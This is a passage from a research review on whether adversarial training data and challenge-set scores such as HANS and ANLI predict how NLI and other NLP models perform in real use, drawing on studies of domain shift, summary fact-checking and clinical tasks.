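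The share of edited items in the training data also differs greatly between studies. Min and colleagues added swapped sentences to BERT's MNLI training data, where they made up less than half a percent of the total. Edited items made up half of the training data in Joshi and He's experiments and about four fifths in Huang and colleagues'. At those levels, the edits are much more likely to cancel useful features. This may be why one narrow kind of edit helped with several constructions in the first study but did harm in the others, though nobody has tested this by varying only the share.

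The number of rounds explains only part of the disagreement between Kaushik and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round and found that training on adversarial data gave worse results than training on ordinary data when models were tested on data from other sources. Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds, and ordinary data also gave better results in the early ones. Adversarial data later overtook it on new hypotheses about familiar premises, but on data from other sources it had no advantage even after 20 rounds.

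Researchers also mean different things by "new data". For NLI, Gokhale and colleagues used challenge sets, including HANS, which targets the same sort of shortcut that filtering is meant to remove. For question answering, they used passages and questions from other sources, and filtering lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 32.9% to 21.4%. Adding ordinary training data from five other question-answering datasets raised it to 42.7%. A method that performs best on challenge sets could be a poor choice for ordinary text, but the NLI experiments didn't include ordinary text, so they can't show whether this happens in NLI.

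The lack of improvement on SNLI and MNLI after ANLI training is also weak evidence that adversarial data has no wider value. RoBERTa had already trained on over 900,000 items from those two datasets, and because some labels are disputed, it could improve by only a few points. Wallace and colleagues recommend repeating their study with more premises. If researchers also kept some premises and entire sources out of training, they could measure whether the advantage of the later rounds extends to unseen text.

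## Whether challenge-set scores predict performance in use

A hospital choosing between two NLI models will usually know each model's accuracy on ordinary test data. Challenge-set scores help only if they improve its guess about which model will make fewer errors on the hospital's own text.

### What would count as evidence

Testing whether challenge-set scores predict performance in use requires many models and three scores for each: accuracy on ordinary test data (o), accuracy on the challenge set (s), and accuracy on a labelled sample of the text the models process in use (u). One way to test whether s helps to predict u among models with the same o is to fit the equation u = a + b × o + c × s, then check whether c is above zero and whether the equation predicts u for new models better than one without s.

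A correlation between challenge-set score (s) and performance in use (u) is not enough, because stronger models tend to do better on everything. The table shows invented data for six models and two jobs.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Challenge score (%) | Accuracy in use, job 1 (%) | Accuracy in use, job 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 62 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 62 | 64 |
| C | 80 | 45 | 71 | 69 |
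| D | 80 | 55 | 71 | 73 |
| E | 90 | 60 | 80 | 78 |
| F | 90 | 70 | 80 | 82 |

The challenge score correlates strongly with accuracy on both jobs (0.93 on job 1 and 0.99 on job 2). On job 1, however, two models with the same ordinary accuracy do equally well even though their challenge scores differ by ten points, so ordinary accuracy is the only predictor needed and c is zero. On job 2, the model with the higher challenge score in each such pair is four points more accurate, so c is 0.4. The hospital therefore has a reason to consider challenge scores only for job 2.

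Real scores are noisier, so a convincing study needs many models with similar accuracy on ordinary test sets. The 100 BERT runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen would suit this well, because they scored about the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS. Testing them on summaries or patient notes would show whether their differences on HANS predict differences there.

In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) came close to this design for question answering by comparing how 32 benchmarks rank 20 modelling approaches. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of approaches that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The benchmark closest to real use is NaturalQuestions, whose questions come from search logs. Its ranking had a τ of 0.84 with SQuAD, an ordinary crowdsourced set,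 and 0.88 with ReCoRD, whose makers removed every item that one strong older model answered correctly. The difference amounts to about four of the 190 pairs, so the filtered set was hardly a better guide than the ordinary one. Because they retrained every approach on each benchmark, the result doesn't show whether a trained model's score on one benchmark predicts its score on another.

### Scores on other sources

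Gupta and colleagues conducted the broadest survey of existing tests for NLI. They reviewed 177 papers from 2020–2022 and collected 101 pairings of a training set with either a challenge set or a test set from another source. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and averaged three runs of each.

On 14 of the 101 pairings, at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary test data and lost no more than three points on data from another source. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these pairings may no longer be adequate tests of robustness. They also found that models had less room to improve on new sources in NLI than in tasks such as claim verification. Every test on which accuracy fell below 44% was a challenge set.

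They then took the models with at least 85% ordinary accuracy and listed the best score on each challenge set. The last column compares that score with the same model's ordinary accuracy.

| Challenge set | Best accuracy (%) | Difference from ordinary accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking NLI | 97.9 | +6.7 |
| Hard part of SNLI | 85.5 | −6.6 |
| Counterfactual SNLI pairs | 82.9 | −9.2 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | −21.1 |
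| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | −21.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0 | −26.1 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 53.5 | −38.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6 | −42.5 |

Gupta and colleagues list 98.9% for both HANS's lexical-overlap items and HANS as a whole. The second figure is probably a mistake, because HANS's three parts are the same size and their best scores average only 80%.

Fine-tuned models can evidently lose little accuracy on some new sources and a great deal on some challenge sets, so a 20-point drop on HANS doesn't imply a 20-point drop elsewhere. Comparing two models' drops on HANS might still show which will lose more on other sources, but the study compares each score only with ordinary accuracy and doesn't test whether challenge scores predict results on other sources.

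Some of a drop may also come from the new data being harder for any model. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate this from a failure to generalise by training a second model on the new data. Let SS be accuracy after training and testing on the original source, ST the same model's accuracy on the target data, and TT accuracy after training and testing on the target. Then

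SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT).

The left side is the drop people usually report. The first term on the right is the loss from training on the wrong data, and the second is the difference in difficulty.

Nie and colleagues reported that a RoBERTa trained without ANLI scored 90.6% on MNLI and averaged 32.8% on ANLI, while one also trained on ANLI averaged 55.7%. Roughly 23 points of the 58-point drop therefore came from not training on ANLI, and 35 came from the difficulty of the items, which was partly due to selecting them against RoBERTa. On the negation stress test, a little training closed nearly all of ESIM's gap, so almost none of that drop came from difficulty.

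Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts between natural domains in seven tasks, including shifts between five MNLI genres. They conclude that challenge sets tend to overstate how badly models cope with new domains. Their benchmark contains no challenge sets, so they couldn't test whether such sets rank models correctly. They also found that fine-tuned models did best on the domain they were trained on, while large language models given a few examples often did better on new domains. In those cases, accuracy on the training domain picks the wrong model for new domains, so a challenge-set score could help predict which model will do better.

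### A different kind of shift

Challenge-set scores may not predict performance in use, partly because challenge sets don't differ from ordinary text in the way that text from a new domain does. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares what people must know to produce each kind of data. Researchers only have to find existing text from a new domain, but to write a set like HANS they have to suspect a particular bias, and an automated attack needs a model to query. The mix of difficulties in a challenge set therefore depends on its makers' suspicions or a model's weaknesses rather than on what people ordinarily write.

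Arora, Huang and He make a related argument in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021). They divide a text's features into background features, which are unrelated to the label, and semantic features, which help determine it. Moving from film reviews to book reviews mostly changes the background features, whereas encountering a new category changes the semantic ones. They tried to detect unfamiliar input using either a language model's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability, or a classifier's confidence in its answer.

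The table shows results for models trained on MNLI. Each figure is the chance that a detector rates a random item from the new set as more unusual than a random MNLI item, so random guessing would give 50%.

| New data | Perplexity (%) | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 |
| RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| HANS | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| Stress test: spelling | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| Stress test: negation | 44.5 | 60.5 |
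| Stress test: numbers | 27.5 | 75.8 |
| Stress test: length | 19.6 | 51.6 |
| Stress test: antonyms | 4.5 | 55.3 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that challenge sets expose weaknesses in both detectors. The perplexity results support this for the stress tests. Repeated text is easy for a language model to predict, so a hypothesis that copies the premise, or a premise with "and true is true" added five times, scores as more normal than MNLI text. The results for HANS support the conclusion less well, because perplexity detected HANS almost perfectly, and confidence was about as poor at detecting SNLI, which is not a challenge set, as at detecting HANS. "Challenge set" covers several kinds of shift, and evidence that one set predicts errors in use would not show that the others do.

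Detecting unusual input also does not show how much accuracy will drop. The same RoBERTa model lost only 4.4 points when tested on SNLI instead of MNLI, although perplexity could often be used to distinguish the two datasets.

### Checking summaries against their sources

An NLI model can check a summary by taking the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) tested five models on this task. For each summary sentence, the method computes the model's probability that each article sentence entails it and keeps the highest. It averages these values over the summary and picks the summary with the highest average.

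The first test used 107 news articles, each with at least one correct and one incorrect summary among five candidates. The second used 373 article sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence.

| NLI model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Picked an incorrect summary (%) | Preferred the incorrect sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 86.4 (SNLI) | 51.4 | 42.6 |
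| ESIM | 88.5 (SNLI) | 39.3 | 32.4 |
| InferSent | 70.3 (MNLI) | 38.3 | 41.3 |
| Shortcut-stacked encoder | 73.7 (MNLI) | 45.8 | 37.3 |
| BERT | 83.6 (MNLI) | 28.0 | 35.9 |
| Random choice | – | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| People | – | – | 16.1 |

Falke and colleagues conclude that NLI accuracy does not transfer directly to checking summaries. But the SNLI and MNLI figures aren't comparable with each other, and within each dataset, ranking the models by ordinary accuracy gives the same order as the sentence test. On whole summaries, the order differs for one pair, with InferSent beating the shortcut-stacked encoder by eight articles despite its lower ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy therefore predicted the ranking better than the paper suggests, though it predicted the number of errors poorly.

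Falke and colleagues did not measure challenge scores for the architectures they tested, but other studies did for three of them. On Breaking NLI, BERT did best, ESIM second and Decomposable Attention worst. The order is the same on whole summaries but not on sentence pairs, where ESIM beat BERT by 13 pairs out of 373, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary accuracy also ranks ESIM above Decomposable Attention, and Falke and colleagues used improved versions of both. Three models are too few to show whether the challenge score adds anything to ordinary accuracy.

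Results from training on adversarial items hint that challenge-set scores might predict performance in use. Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, trained three small encoders on MNLI, then added ANLI and reran the sentence test. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 75.3% for BERT, from 78.6% to 82.6% for RoBERTa and from 79.4% to 81.0% for XLNet. They did not test whether the same amount of extra ordinary data would have helped as much. Their BERT also started seven points above Falke and colleagues' BERT, for reasons they could not identify, and that difference is larger than any of the gains. *TRUE* (2022) also uses a model trained on ANLI, a T5 with 11 billion parameters, to check generated text, but neither study relates ANLI scores to how well a model does that checking.

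A weakness that a challenge set reveals may not matter if the task is set up differently. According to *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023), ChatGPT relied heavily on word overlap, the shortcut HANS tests, when it judged a single summary. Yet it scored above the human figure on Falke and colleagues' sentence pairs, where it had to choose between two candidates. In one case it accepted an incorrect summary shown alone, but in a similar case it chose correctly between two. This is probably because both candidates repeat nearly all of the source's words, so overlap can't favour either and the model has to use the small difference between them.

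A model can also score well on a challenge set and do poorly in use, because a job can be hard in ways that the set doesn't cover. Most challenge items have one-sentence premises, while a news article has dozens of sentences. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) reports that a model trained on MNLI ranked sentence pairs reasonably well, but not whole summaries with long premises.

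*MENLI* (2022) uses NLI models to score generated text such as translations. These scorers resisted adversarial edits better than established ones but were not always the best on the standard benchmarks for such scorers, especially in translation. Choosing a scorer by its adversarial results alone would therefore sometimes have meant choosing one that did worse on these benchmarks. Averaging the scores from the two kinds of scorer worked well on both tests.

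### Claims and clinical evidence

There is even less direct evidence outside summarisation. Gupta and colleagues found that claim-verification models still lose accuracy on almost all the other datasets in their study, but did not identify a score that predicts which model will lose least.

In the nearest medical comparison, *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested ten models on adversarial NLI items and on 100 cases from DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnoses. They report both sets of results but don't correlate them. The rank correlation between performance on ANLI's third round and on diagnosis is 0.08. OPT-66B, for example, came third on ANLI but got an F1 of 0.3% on diagnosis, below the 4% that guessing gets. For AdvGLUE's MNLI items, the rank correlation with diagnosis is 0.89.

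This contrast doesn't show that AdvGLUE predicts medical performance. The study has no scores on ordinary MNLI items, so general ability could explain the 0.89. Most of the models scored close to chance on ANLI, so their order there is largely noise. GPT-J and BLOOM also have identical scores on all seven of the other datasets, perhaps because both kept giving one default answer. The medical task also differs from NLI, because it involves choosing among 50 diagnoses.

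Whether challenge-set scores predict performance in use appears to be an open question for biomedical NLI. The papers that introduced BioNLI and NLI4CT-P do not compare models' scores with their errors in a clinic or a literature search. The SemEval-2024 correlations don't measure performance in use either, since they relate scores on original statements to scores on edited versions of the same statements. Models with high BioNLI scores may well make fewer errors in practice, but nobody has shown that BioNLI scores predict this more reliably than ordinary biomedical test scores do.

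### Whether accuracy is enough

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness largely comes with accuracy. If this were entirely true, separate robustness tests would be unnecessary. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets and asked every question in 24 ways, varying the wording, the number of solved examples, the random noise in the prompt and the randomness of the model's output. A model counts as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agree.

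Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, models were 95–97% accurate and gave the same answer all 24 times on 81–94% of items. If errors had been independent, a model with 97% accuracy would have done so on only about 48% of items (0.97²⁴). The researchers conclude that models become robust once they master a task, and that measuring robustness separately may deserve less emphasis.

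Accuracy and consistency do rise together, but most of this pattern probably comes from differences between datasets. Average accuracy ranges from 45% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 97% on IMDB, and every model is less consistent on hard questions. Differences between datasets don't help anyone choose between two models for one job. Near the top of the scale, the pattern is also partly arithmetic. If average accuracy is 99.9% over 24 answers per question, at most 2.4% of questions can have any wrong answers, so the model must be consistent on nearly all questions.

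The paper contains counterexamples. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are within a point of each other in accuracy, at about 94%, but the larger model is consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Llama 4 Scout is 88% accurate, but the published figures imply that it is consistent on about 75%. Someone choosing by accuracy would have no reason to prefer the larger gpt-oss model and would wrongly expect Scout to be the least consistent.

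Results from ToRR, an older benchmark of questions about tables that the paper uses as further support, raise another problem. On FinQA, one of its datasets, Llama 3.1 8B was the least accurate of 14 models, scoring 4%, but was rated the most robust. ToRR measures robustness by how much a model's score on an item varies, so a model that is always wrong counts as perfectly stable, as it does under NLI4CT-P's consistency measure. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is −0.11. Without Llama 3.1 8B it is 0.61, which is still far too weak for accuracy to replace a measure of robustness.

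Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that their claim is narrower than their title suggests. They tested only harmless changes to the prompt, not adversarial attacks or edits that change the right answer, and none of their six datasets is an NLI set. Existing results, such as those from the 100 BERT runs, contradict a broader claim. Gupta and colleagues' 19 models all scored above 89% at spotting duplicate questions, but one, OPT-125M, scored only 51% on CheckList, a collection of simple tests of the skills the task needs.

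Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in robustness, and the remaining question is whether that difference affects their errors in use.

### Users and opponents

Whether challenge-set scores predict performance in use depends partly on who writes the text. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates deliberately manipulated prompts from unexpected situations in ordinary use. It lists spelling mistakes in the first category, although users also make them by accident. The same misspelled sentence can come from a tired nurse or from someone trying to get past a filter, so the sentence alone doesn't show which category it belongs to.

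A random sample of users' text shows how often sentences that fool the model occur in ordinary use, but they occur more often when an opponent is looking for them. If each attempt has an independent chance e of fooling the model, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. A model that is wrong on only 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts. Once an attempt has worked, the opponent can repeat it until somebody fixes the model.

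An average score on a fixed challenge set is therefore a weak guide to security. The number of attempts skilled people need to fool the particular system would be more useful, and "Adversarial NLI" reports this for its target models. Automated attacks can help find inputs that fool the system, although their success rates are exaggerated.

An opponent also works under different constraints from a researcher. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who alters a fake news story to get it past a detector. The story doesn't have to keep its exact meaning or read well to a linguist, as long as it still misleads readers. A test for that detector should allow any edit that leaves the story misleading, including rewrites that TextFooler's similarity threshold would reject. People who write patient notes have no reason to fool the model, so a hospital would learn more from a few hundred labelled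 notes of its own.
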